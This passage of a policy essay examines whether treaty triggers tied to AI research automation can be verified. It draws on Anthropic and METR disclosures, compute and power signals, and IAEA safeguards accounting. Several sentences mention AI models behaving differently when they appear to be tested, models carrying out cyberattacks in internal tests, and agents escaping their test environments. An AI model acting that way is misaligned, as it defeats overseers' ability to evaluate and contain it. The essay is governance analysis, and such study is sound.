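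The terms of review have improved too. For a separate review of the August report's section on misaligned models, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing, which is how the public knows that most of the best evidence is absent.

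Bad faith is an unlikely explanation for the events of 2026. A company that wanted to hide its acceleration would not have invited METR to measure it, and much of the criticism above is possible only because Anthropic disclosed so much. Other developers' thresholds may be just as hard to apply and have drawn less attention because fewer outsiders have examined them closely.

### Good faith when a crossing has consequences

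Under the current policy, crossing the threshold would place a fairly small burden on Anthropic. It would have to accept outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. It also plans precautions for models at this level, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems, but a number of these are already under way.

The demanding duty is for Anthropic to delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A similar duty applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level has strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. In both cases, Anthropic makes a further judgment about its competitors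 before it has to slow down.

A treaty that required a pause would change developers' incentives to report. Today, reporting rapid acceleration may help a developer impress investors and attract researchers. Under such a treaty, the same report could force it to stop its most valuable project. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. If that reading is right, a binding threshold would require Anthropic to announce when it had to stop pursuing its own strategy. Developers' openness in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave under such a treaty.

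The trigger could fire late without anyone lying. Suppose a developer makes three debatable choices: which period to use as the baseline, which models to include and how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. Each choice makes the result 10 percent lower than a neutral analyst's. The developer then reports 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, of the neutral figure, so its figure reaches 2 only when the neutral one reaches 2.74. In the earlier example, where the factor rises by 0.1 a month, the declaration comes more than seven months late. An auditor would struggle to object to any one of the choices, because METR's alternative methods produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

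Honest companies also make mistakes that outsiders are badly placed to catch. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, points out that Anthropic disclosed in the August report an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it now judged the past risk from chemical and biological weapons to be worse than it had first assessed. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the error, but anyone relying on its figures during those eleven months would have made the same mistake.

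Good faith is probably enough for a voluntary policy, where a late or generous determination mostly damages the company's own credibility. A treaty needs more, because the other parties would be giving something up in return and would need a way to know when the promised action was required. A Chinese negotiator has no more reason to trust McCandlish's judgement than an American negotiator has to trust that of someone in the same role at a Chinese developer, even if both officials are honest.

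Anthropic writes in its recommendations for the industry that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. Of the four roles companies now hold, this would move the declaration and much of the interpretation to third parties.

Having someone other than the developer produce the data would be much harder. METR got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and the planned check on how Anthropic divided its computing power did not go ahead. An independent body with only those rights would have to base its decisions on the evidence the developer had agreed to show.

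## Concealment and the signals outsiders can see

In 1986, detectors at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant picked up fallout from Chernobyl without Moscow's cooperation. An inspector who sees only what an AI developer agrees to show has no comparable signal. How much other evidence could compensate depends partly on who is hiding information, what they are hiding, and from whom.

A developer can hide results from its own government without building a secret laboratory. It can delay a report, choose a convenient baseline or redact the most informative evidence. Subpoenas, audits and protections for employees who speak up give the government strong ways to respond.

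A government can also hide a programme from other governments. The state with the power to investigate the developer is then protecting it, so rivals have to rely on whatever crosses the border, such as chip shipments, satellite images and people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect every party to such an agreement to want assurance that the others are not running secret projects.

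Finally, a model may perform differently when it appears to be under test, so a developer's results can be wrong without anyone at the company intending it. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Why nobody wants to report first

If a treaty restricts any developer that reports crossing a threshold, and two developers are close to it, the first to report has to slow down while the other carries on. If a report instead triggers restrictions on everyone, the reporting company loses no ground to its rival, but it still gives up the value of its own work and has to explain to investors why it reported. Either way, each company would prefer the other to report. The leading company will usually cross first, so the company whose report matters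 most is also under the most pressure to stay silent.

A government that learns its own developer has crossed the threshold may also be tempted to hide it to keep the advantage, especially if it suspects that a rival crossed months ago and said nothing.

The incentive to report is weaker for a research programme than for an outbreak. Reporting an outbreak is the better choice if *R*, the loss from restrictions, is less than *p*(*R* + *S*), where *p* is the chance of discovery and *S* is the extra penalty for silence. A hidden outbreak usually gets worse for the government hiding it, whereas a hidden research programme keeps producing something valuable. If *G* is the value of the progress made while the programme is hidden, reporting it is the better choice only when *R* is less than *p*(*R* + *S*) − *G*.

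If *G* is half of *R* and outsiders have an even chance of finding out, the penalty *S* must exceed twice *R* before honesty is the better choice. If their chance is one in five, *S* must exceed six and a half times *R*. A treaty seems unlikely to impose a penalty that large on a great power, so the incentive to be honest depends heavily on *p*, the chance that outsiders find out.

### Model 2

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had developed two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that staff "heavily used" the stronger one, known only as Model 2, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. Anthropic considered Model 2 noticeably better than Mythos 5 for much of its internal work, though a smaller improvement than Mythos Preview had been in April.

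Anthropic's report described the company as it stood on 15 July, so staff had probably been using Model 2 for at least a month before the public heard of it. The one earlier hint came in June, when Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests and said that one of them was unreleased. Outsiders could infer that such a model existed, but not how good it was or what Anthropic was using it for.

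Companies in every industry test products before they sell them, but an internal AI model can speed up research from the day staff start using it. The system that matters most for a research-automation trigger may therefore be one that outsiders can't test.

In December, Anthropic still had unreleased models stronger than its public ones. When Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, the accompanying charts included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. The September model scored 181.8 and the November model 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by December. Between June and November, the best public Claude score rose by 9.5 points, or about 1.9 a month. At that pace, the November model's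 lead of 6.9 points equals roughly three and a half months of progress.

Outside testers sometimes get access to internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But access required the companies' consent, and METR had agreed that any participant could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

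### Power, chips and the size of a training run

Electricity is probably the closest physical counterpart to fallout. A large data centre needs a grid connection, cooling equipment and a building that satellites can photograph. Construction takes a year or more, so outsiders can see this evidence before any computing starts, which is an advantage over a radiation monitor.

Data on computing can show outsiders how much capacity a company has, but not when AI began to do more of its research. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Capacity roughly tripled each year, and growth that steady doesn't indicate when such a change happened. The figures also come from OpenAI itself, and Epoch AI is unsure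 whether they include the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers.

Most AI chips are not used for frontier research. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest is used to serve cloud customers or to recommend videos and adverts. Chip counts can also understate what the chips can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

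Outsiders can't easily tell a chip that is testing a new training method from one that is answering a customer's question. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every company log its workloads in chip-hours and record the purpose of each. In their example, research on capabilities takes 66 percent of a company's compute normally and 20 percent during a slowdown. They judge the basic method too weak to withstand companies with a strong motive to cheat, but estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. Even that accuracy would depend on logs kept inside the company, which other countries can't collect from a distance the way they can sample the air for radioactive material.

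Many proposals, and some laws, rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders try to estimate it from chip purchases, prices and running speeds. On 2 December, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations.

Two days later, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that many took far fewer. Kaplan said this was because better algorithms now account for most of the growth in ability, so the size of a training run is a poor guide to how capable the resulting model is. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier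 without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any run, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

A rough calculation shows how much smaller the site would be. The calculation assumes that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, that the developer achieves 40 percent of that speed in practice, and that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Operations in the run | Chips needed for three months | Power | Who uses this figure |
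|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | California and New York, to define frontier models in law |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | Anthropic, which has asked for this lower legal threshold since June |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | Scher and colleagues, as the limit above which they would ban training |

A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about a fortieth of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and less with newer chips. The smallest run in the table draws about as much electricity as 400 American homes.

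In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an online discussion that started the next day, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov cut his outside estimate of the hardware one family of Claude models took from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. But he pointed out that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶, and that dangerous abilities might still require runs of that size.

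Outsiders can't check Kaplan's statement either. Anthropic has an interest in it because low figures support its request for a lower legal threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that such a threshold could burden smaller developers and help richer ones. But a lower threshold would also bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules, which makes a purely commercial motive less likely.

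If the statement is accurate, training compute is a weak signal for outsiders for two reasons. Outsiders misjudged how much was used, by a factor of ten or more if Sacks's figure applied to these models, and the amount is a poorer guide to ability than it used to be. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had warned of the second problem when companies turned to reasoning models, which get more of their ability from computation after the initial training.

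Total compute is a more reliable signal. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic described compute in September as "among the most verifiable inputs" to the process. A government could hide one training run in a modest building, but unless it copied somebody else's results, it would have more trouble hiding the thousands of experiments that made the run efficient.

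### Spending, hiring and releases

Company accounts can show whether a developer is spending more on computers relative to salaries, as one would expect if AI were replacing researchers. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year. But a surge in customers or a rise in chip prices would produce the same growth. Public companies also typically report a quarter's figures weeks after the quarter ends. A share offering can reveal more, as Anthropic's filing did, but a state programme has no shareholders and can spread its costs across several ministries.

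Hiring is harder to interpret because automation could increase or reduce it. A developer whose models do most of the coding may stop recruiting junior engineers, or it may recruit more people than before because each of them now gets more done. Job adverts and professional profiles would show either change within a few months, but an ordinary budget cut or a new sales office would produce similar changes.

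The more telling evidence of a secret state programme might be people who disappear from view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. He could infer this because physicists normally published. The leading AI companies already keep much of their best work to themselves, so silence from one more group would attract less attention.

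Release dates are public immediately. More frequent releases with larger improvements would be consistent with faster research, but a company can also split the same progress across more models or rush a release to keep up with a competitor. A period without releases is just as ambiguous. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If no large new model appears next spring, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the delay worked, research stalled or Anthropic kept the model for its own use.

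### Test scores and discoveries

Anyone with access to a released model can test it, so public scores are the best outside evidence of how fast AI is improving, though they are much weaker evidence of the cause. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI examined four measures, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and attributed it to reasoning models.

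A treaty trigger set on public scores might therefore have come close to firing in 2024, before AI agents could do much research. Agreement between the two indices is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they test many of the same models and both rely on tasks a computer can mark.

More disclosure doesn't always settle disagreements about AI progress. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The models' measured capabilities did not speed up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about what the difference means.

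Public scores have one useful protection against cheating. Kaplan argues that a developer facing a limit could make its pretraining loss look worse with almost no commercial harm, because customers don't choose models for their low loss. To look worse on broad tests of ability, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. This protection covers only models on sale, because an internal model has no customers and no public score.

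One advantage of counting discoveries is that developers don't control most of the entries. In a METR *Note* dated 14 August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush studied public time series of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had accelerated them. The entries are dated and other people can often verify them, so these series are more like a network of monitoring stations than like anything a company publishes about itself.

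The rates at which people prove theorems and report software flaws measure something different from AI research automation. If mathematicians prove more theorems with a public model, that shows the model is useful to mathematicians. The rate of new proofs could also rise because more people are looking for them or because somebody offers a prize. Mythos Preview was the first model able to find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically, so a jump in reported flaws after April could reflect that single skill.

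Discoveries also reach the public late. People who find a software flaw often keep it quiet until there is a fix, and a difficult proof can take months to check. Discoveries made by an unreleased model aren't counted unless its developer publishes them.

The series closest to AI research comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A METR note from April separated the improvements made by people from those made by AI agents. But each attempt in the contest takes little compute, so agents can try many ideas. Research on the largest models allows far fewer attempts, so agents that do well in the contest may help much less there.

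### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

An employee can supply the developer's own estimate of its acceleration, which none of these signals contains. An insider can also expose a false figure within days, as the retired surgeon in Beijing did during SARS. Any Anthropic employee who receives the unredacted Risk Report would know if the public version were badly misleading.

Whistleblowers may come forward in a week or never, though, and they may have a grievance or have seen only part of the project. Many employees own shares that a pause could make less valuable, and those in a state programme would risk prison for speaking out. Automation also reduces the number of possible witnesses, because a project in which AI does nine-tenths of the work needs fewer people who understand it.

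Intelligence services are the only ones on this list whose job is to find what another government is hiding. They can intercept messages, recruit sources and steal documents, and they may learn of a programme early or years late. They also make mistakes. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq on the basis of intelligence about weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Even correct intelligence is hard to use in a treaty, because a government often can't show its evidence without exposing the source. Swedish scientists, by contrast, could publish their filter readings, and anyone with a detector could repeat them.

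### The case for combining weak signals

People who work on verifying AI agreements are more optimistic than this list suggests. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. Scher and colleagues would find the chips already in use by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, open-source research, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers. A government hiding a programme would have to evade all of these methods at once.

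Kaplan's disclosure is also less of a problem for Scher and colleagues' proposal than for the American laws. The proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that many Claude models stayed under, and require approval for those above 10²². Three or four chips could reach the lower limit in three months. That is far too few chips to notice from a power bill, so the scheme relies on knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues accept that advances in AI methods could weaken it.

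Several weak signals can together be strong evidence of a secret programme, but much less so if they share an innocent cause. Suppose a government puts the chance that a rival has a secret programme at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. It then observes unusual power use, unusual chip purchases and a group of researchers who have stopped publishing, each three times as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't. If the three signals are independent, they multiply the odds by 27, to 3 to 1, and the chance rises to 75 percent. If all three result from something like a national boom in commercial AI, they are worth little more than one signal, and the chance rises only to about 25 percent.

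Signals work best in combination when they fail for different reasons. A satellite image and a defector's testimony are a stronger pair than a satellite image and an electricity bill. With enough different kinds of signals, a government could plausibly find a large undeclared site, though perhaps not soon enough if the site needs only 45 megawatts.

Finding a site is a different task from determining whether a developer has crossed a threshold for research automation. Outsiders know that Anthropic exists and roughly how much computing it buys, but in October 2026 they could not have determined from any combination of satellite images, financial accounts and job adverts whether its acceleration factor was 1.6 or 2.4.

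## How nuclear safeguards handle a quantity that rises gradually

Like AI capabilities, weapons-usable nuclear material can build up gradually and in secret. A country could collect enough plutonium for a bomb by removing 22 grams a day from a civilian plant for a year, and no explosion or radioactive cloud would mark the day it had enough. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has nevertheless governed this process since 1970. Under the treaty, member countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the checks by which the IAEA verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Since safeguards can work under these conditions, gradual growth and concealment alone are not enough to defeat a treaty trigger.

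### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA defines a significant quantity of nuclear material as the approximate amount for which it cannot exclude "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device", including an allowance for material lost during manufacture. For each type of material, the agency's 2001 safeguards glossary also sets a deadline for detecting that a significant quantity has gone missing. The deadlines roughly match the time a well-prepared country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

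| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One to three weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One to three weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

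The agency may allow itself longer in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

These quantities are conventions. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would require inspections about twice as often. Because the IAEA is short of money, the choice of value is political as well as technical.

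### The balance equation and its margin of error

Inspectors then audit the plant's accounts. Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, starts the year with *B* kilograms of plutonium, receives *X*, ships out *Y* and measures *E* at the end. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is the amount that should be there minus the amount that the plant measures:

MUF = (*B* + *X* − *Y*) − *E*

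A plant that starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg should have 600 kg left. If it measures only 560 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg, or five significant quantities. That doesn't mean anyone has taken it. Plutonium sticks to equipment and leaves with the waste, and every measurement has some error. The MUF should be zero where staff can count sealed items, but the agency expects a gap where material flows as a liquid or powder.

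The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists an expected measurement error of 1 percent (one standard deviation) for plutonium reprocessing, so about two-thirds of results should fall within 1 percent of the true value. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, 1 percent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Measurement error alone could easily account for the missing 40 kg in the example.

To decide when a gap is suspicious, inspectors assume that nothing is missing and calculate how often error alone would produce a gap that large. They can make two mistakes: raising a false alarm or missing a real diversion, the agency's term for taking material out of peaceful use. The agency's outside advisers recommended a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms in fewer than 5 percent of cases, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

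At the example plant, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent puts the alarm level at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. The loss of a single significant quantity would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, barely more than the 5 percent when nothing is missing. A loss of 80 kg would set it off about one time in four. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss has to be twice the alarm level, or 263 kg, about 33 significant quantities.

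Real plants have the same problem. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) cites a 1990 estimate for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that inspectors using an annual balance could reliably detect only losses above 246 kg. The IAEA had acknowledged that it could not meet its own goal in such plants, and for a time it used a looser goal based on what its instruments could detect.

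The accounting method is therefore much weaker than the precise-looking figure of 8 kg suggests. But nuclear inspectors do settle how much certainty is enough, because they choose their error rates before they see the result. The hypothetical AI treaty with a trigger at 2 left that question open.

### How inspectors compensate

One remedy is to balance the books more often. With a monthly balance, the example plant handles about 667 kg between checks, so the 1 percent error shrinks to 6.7 kg and the smallest loss inspectors can reliably detect falls to about 22 kg. With a weekly balance, that loss falls to about 5 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so inspectors estimate the contents of pipes and tanks while the plant is running. This method, called near-real-time accounting, adds errors of its own.

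More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, twelve independent monthly tests would produce at least one in almost half of all years. Lowering the chance to 1 percent, the example in the 2022 glossary, would reduce that to about one year in nine, but inspectors would miss more real losses. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or even switch off the equipment.

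A patient thief could take two-thirds of a kilogram of nuclear material a month. Inspectors add up the gaps between recorded and measured material over several periods to look for a trend, but this doesn't remove a constant error, such as one from a badly calibrated tank.

A plant could also falsify its records, so inspectors measure some of the containers themselves. If *N* containers hold equal amounts and a thief would have to empty *D* of them to get a significant quantity, inspectors need to check about *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)) containers, where *β* is the chance they will accept of missing the theft. With 100 containers of 2 kg each, the thief has to empty four. Inspectors then need to check 44 containers for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty, or six for a 20 percent chance. The agency has used both levels, depending on how much assurance it wanted.

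Inspectors rely on seals, cameras and radiation detectors at exits for whatever accounting misses. These make it harder to move plutonium without leaving evidence, but they don't measure how much a plant holds. Kuperman and colleagues caution that cameras and seals can't cover many parts of a reprocessing plant because there are too many pipes, valves and pumps.

The IAEA began planning for Rokkasho in 1987, before construction. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, describe how inspectors identified nearly 100 tanks and other vessels that mattered for safeguards and watched the operator calibrate the most important ones three times. They also scanned the pipework with a laser so they could later check it for changes. The operator's early design information helped, but its contracts made the design hard to change. Lyman doubted that even this system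 could meet the agency's detection goals, and criticised the decision to have inspectors share a laboratory with the operator.

Safeguards have a mixed record with gaps that grow gradually. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the gap between recorded and measured plutonium had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. Inspectors wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes used to handle plutonium powder and measure what had stuck inside. The operator refused until a campaign group made the gap public. The operator then spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing the boxes, and took more than two years to get the gap below 10 kg.

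At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium into a sealed cell. Nobody noticed for eight months, although the operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational. The accounting staff gave the first warning in March 2005, when they saw that less material was arriving than they expected from the records. Several of the safety instruments that should have detected the leak were not working properly.

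### The caps in the Iran agreement

Numerical limits work much better when the stock is small and easy to measure. In its 2015 agreement with six other governments, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent uranium-235 and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. Anyone can calculate from atomic weights that 300 kg of the gas contains 202.8 kg of uranium.

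The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) reports that on 1 July 2019 inspectors verified a stockpile of 205.0 kg of uranium, only 2.2 kg, or about 1 percent, over the limit. Of this, 184.1 kg was in gas and the rest was in oxides, fuel and scrap. Inspectors counted the stockpile under rules that the nuclear agreement's joint commission had settled by January 2017. A week later, the IAEA reported that it had used online monitors to verify enrichment above 3.67 percent at the Natanz plant. Iran estimated the level at about 4.5 percent.

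Detection was easy in this case because Iran acted openly. President Hassan Rouhani had said in May that Iran would exceed the caps unless it got sanctions relief, and Iran announced the stockpile breach itself (Arms Control Association, *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*). Inspectors still had access at the end of August, when *UN Atomic Watchdog* (Metzler, 2019) reported that the stockpile was growing. The episode is therefore good evidence that inspectors can measure a gradual crossing, but weak evidence that they can detect a concealed one.

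The stockpile cap was also far below the dangerous amount. At 3.67 percent enrichment, 202.8 kg of uranium contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. Other governments therefore learned of the breach while Iran was still well short of the material for one bomb, but they did not agree on a response. The United States had left the agreement in 2018, and Iran continued to enrich.

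### Plutonium and AI capability compared

Nuclear safeguards depend on a physical unit of measurement, the conservation of matter, declared sites, and inspectors with rights of access. AI capability, by its nature, has no physical unit and is not conserved. Declared sites and inspector access are missing for AI only because governments have not required them.

A kilogram of plutonium is the same in Japan as in Iran, and inspectors can add the contents of one tank to those of another. Governments that disagree about whether 4 kg or 8 kg is dangerous can still agree on how much a plant holds. With AI, they would argue about the measurement as well as the threshold. AI abilities also don't add up the way kilograms do. Two models that can each do half of a researcher's tasks may together do all of them, or only half if both can do the same ones.

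Governments could agree on a unit of AI capability, such as a score on a fixed set of tests, much as economists agreed on how to calculate national income. That would reduce the arguments, but models improve until a set of tests can no longer tell them apart, and governments would have to decide again where to put the threshold on each new set. A score also has no fixed relation to the danger, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and on the skill of its designers.

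Conservation of matter is harder to replace, because the balance equation relies on it. A thief who takes 8 kg of plutonium leaves the plant 8 kg short, even if the instruments are too crude to detect the loss. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so a developer that starts the year with one model, receives none, ships none and ends with one has zero material unaccounted for (MUF), even if a copy is running in another country.

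AI capability can also rise without new equipment or materials. A better training method may fit on a page, and a researcher can take it to another company from memory. A country that invents a better centrifuge still has to build centrifuges and feed uranium into them, but a developer with better algorithms can produce a stronger model on the computers it already has. Kaplan's account suggests that this is already the main route to progress.

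AI chips are physical objects, so inspectors could keep a balance of them. This would be easier in one respect than accounting for plutonium, because chips are separate items and the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. But a chip, like a centrifuge, is a machine for making the dangerous thing, and the number of chips needed keeps falling. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, the computation needed for a given ability falls to one eighty-first in four years. The IAEA's significant quantities for uranium have not changed since at least 1980. Governments find it hard to revise those values even once, and they would have to revise an equivalent figure for chips every year.

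Governments created the duties to declare nuclear material and give inspectors access, and they could create similar duties for AI. A country under full safeguards must declare its nuclear material and give the IAEA the designs of its plants. Refusing access or breaking a seal counts as a possible sign of diversion, even if the plutonium accounts balance. AI developers have no comparable international duty, and METR could look inside Anthropic only because the company agreed.

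Commercial secrecy is a serious obstacle to such a duty, but the nuclear industry also objected to inspections on those grounds. In 2004, Brazil hid much of its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings to protect its technology, but it reached an agreement with the IAEA on inspections later that year. Governments can also withdraw access. Iran stopped allowing the additional monitoring under the 2015 agreement in February 2021 and removed IAEA cameras the following year, after which inspectors could no longer fully reconstruct what it had produced.

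The nuclear record therefore shows that a treaty can set a threshold for a gradual and concealable process. It gives much less reason to think that inspectors could apply the same method to AI, even with full access. At Thorp, the accounting staff could tell that material was missing before anyone had found the broken pipe, because they knew how much plutonium had gone in and could not account for all of it. Inspectors at an AI developer could read every log and interview every researcher, but without a known total to compare against, they could not check whether they had found everything.

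## Which parts of treaty trigger design still work

AI research automation is hard to measure, but this mostly affects two parts of a trigger, the condition and the observer. Treaties also specify who must report, who may ask questions, how quickly others must answer, and when emergency measures end. Drafters wrote many of these rules for situations that were nearly as unclear.

### Early warnings and awkward questions

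The nuclear notification convention also covers releases that are only likely, so nobody has to wait for a discrete event and neighbours get time to prepare. The health regulations now contain similar wording. The amended text of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines a pandemic emergency as a disease outbreak that "has, or is at high risk of having" wide international spread and that meets other conditions.

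An AI agreement could require a developer to report once it estimates at least a one-in-four chance of reaching an acceleration factor of 2 within six months. In the earlier example, where the factor starts at 1.0 and rises by 0.1 a month, a developer with a perfect forecast would report in month 4, at a factor of 1.4. A less certain developer would report sooner. Anthropic's warning to investors about its own threshold would probably have counted as such a report.

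Outsiders can't detect a forecast, so a developer could avoid writing down an alarming one. That would be harder if the developer had to hand over the forecasts it already makes for other purposes, such as deciding how many computers to buy, because it needs those to be accurate.

If a government stays silent, the WHO can act on unofficial reports and demand a reply. It needs only enough outside evidence to justify a question. This standard suits AI, where the outside signals are weak. An employee's complaint or an unexplained jump in test scores can't establish that a developer has crossed a threshold, but either is a good reason to ask. Under an AI agreement, an international body could send written questions to a developer through its government, and tell the other parties if it got no answer within three days.

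The right to ask questions does not give a treaty body the right to investigate. Patel and George point out that the WHO can't help investigate an outbreak without the government's permission, and think this contributed to the late notification of COVID-19. They want the regulations to give organisations other than governments a larger role in detecting and reporting outbreaks. An AI body that could only ask questions might get prompt but uninformative answers, so someone would also need the means to check them.

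### Deadlines that start too late

The nuclear convention requires contact points that are always available. This obligation doesn't depend on any event, and it costs very little. For AI, the person on duty would need to be able to reach someone who knows about the developer's unreleased models. Such a contact would be most useful in a sudden incident, like the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environments in July 2026.

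Deadlines are harder to copy. The nuclear convention requires notice "forthwith", while the health regulations allow 24 hours. A fixed limit makes it possible to prove that a government was late, but the 24 hours start only once that government has assessed the event. In 2026, health authorities heard of the Ebola deaths on 5 May. Congo's health ministry declared the outbreak on 15 May, after a laboratory had confirmed the virus in eight samples, according to WHO (2026). A deadline that starts with an assessment does not shorten a delay like that. Patel and George cite a WHO consultation in which governments were unsure whether they needed a laboratory diagnosis before notifying anyone. If they did, many would miss the time limits.

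Assessing AI research automation takes much longer than a blood test. Anthropic published its August report 30 days after the date it described, and METR's review took another twelve weeks. A rule copied from the health regulations would start the reporting deadline only when the developer finished its assessment, so a developer that never finished would face no deadline.

Drafters could count the reporting deadline from a date that requires no judgement, such as the first of every month or the day staff begin using a new internal model. The developer would then have perhaps fourteen days to report the figures it had and could add to them later, as governments do under the nuclear convention.

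### Experts who advise and officials who decide

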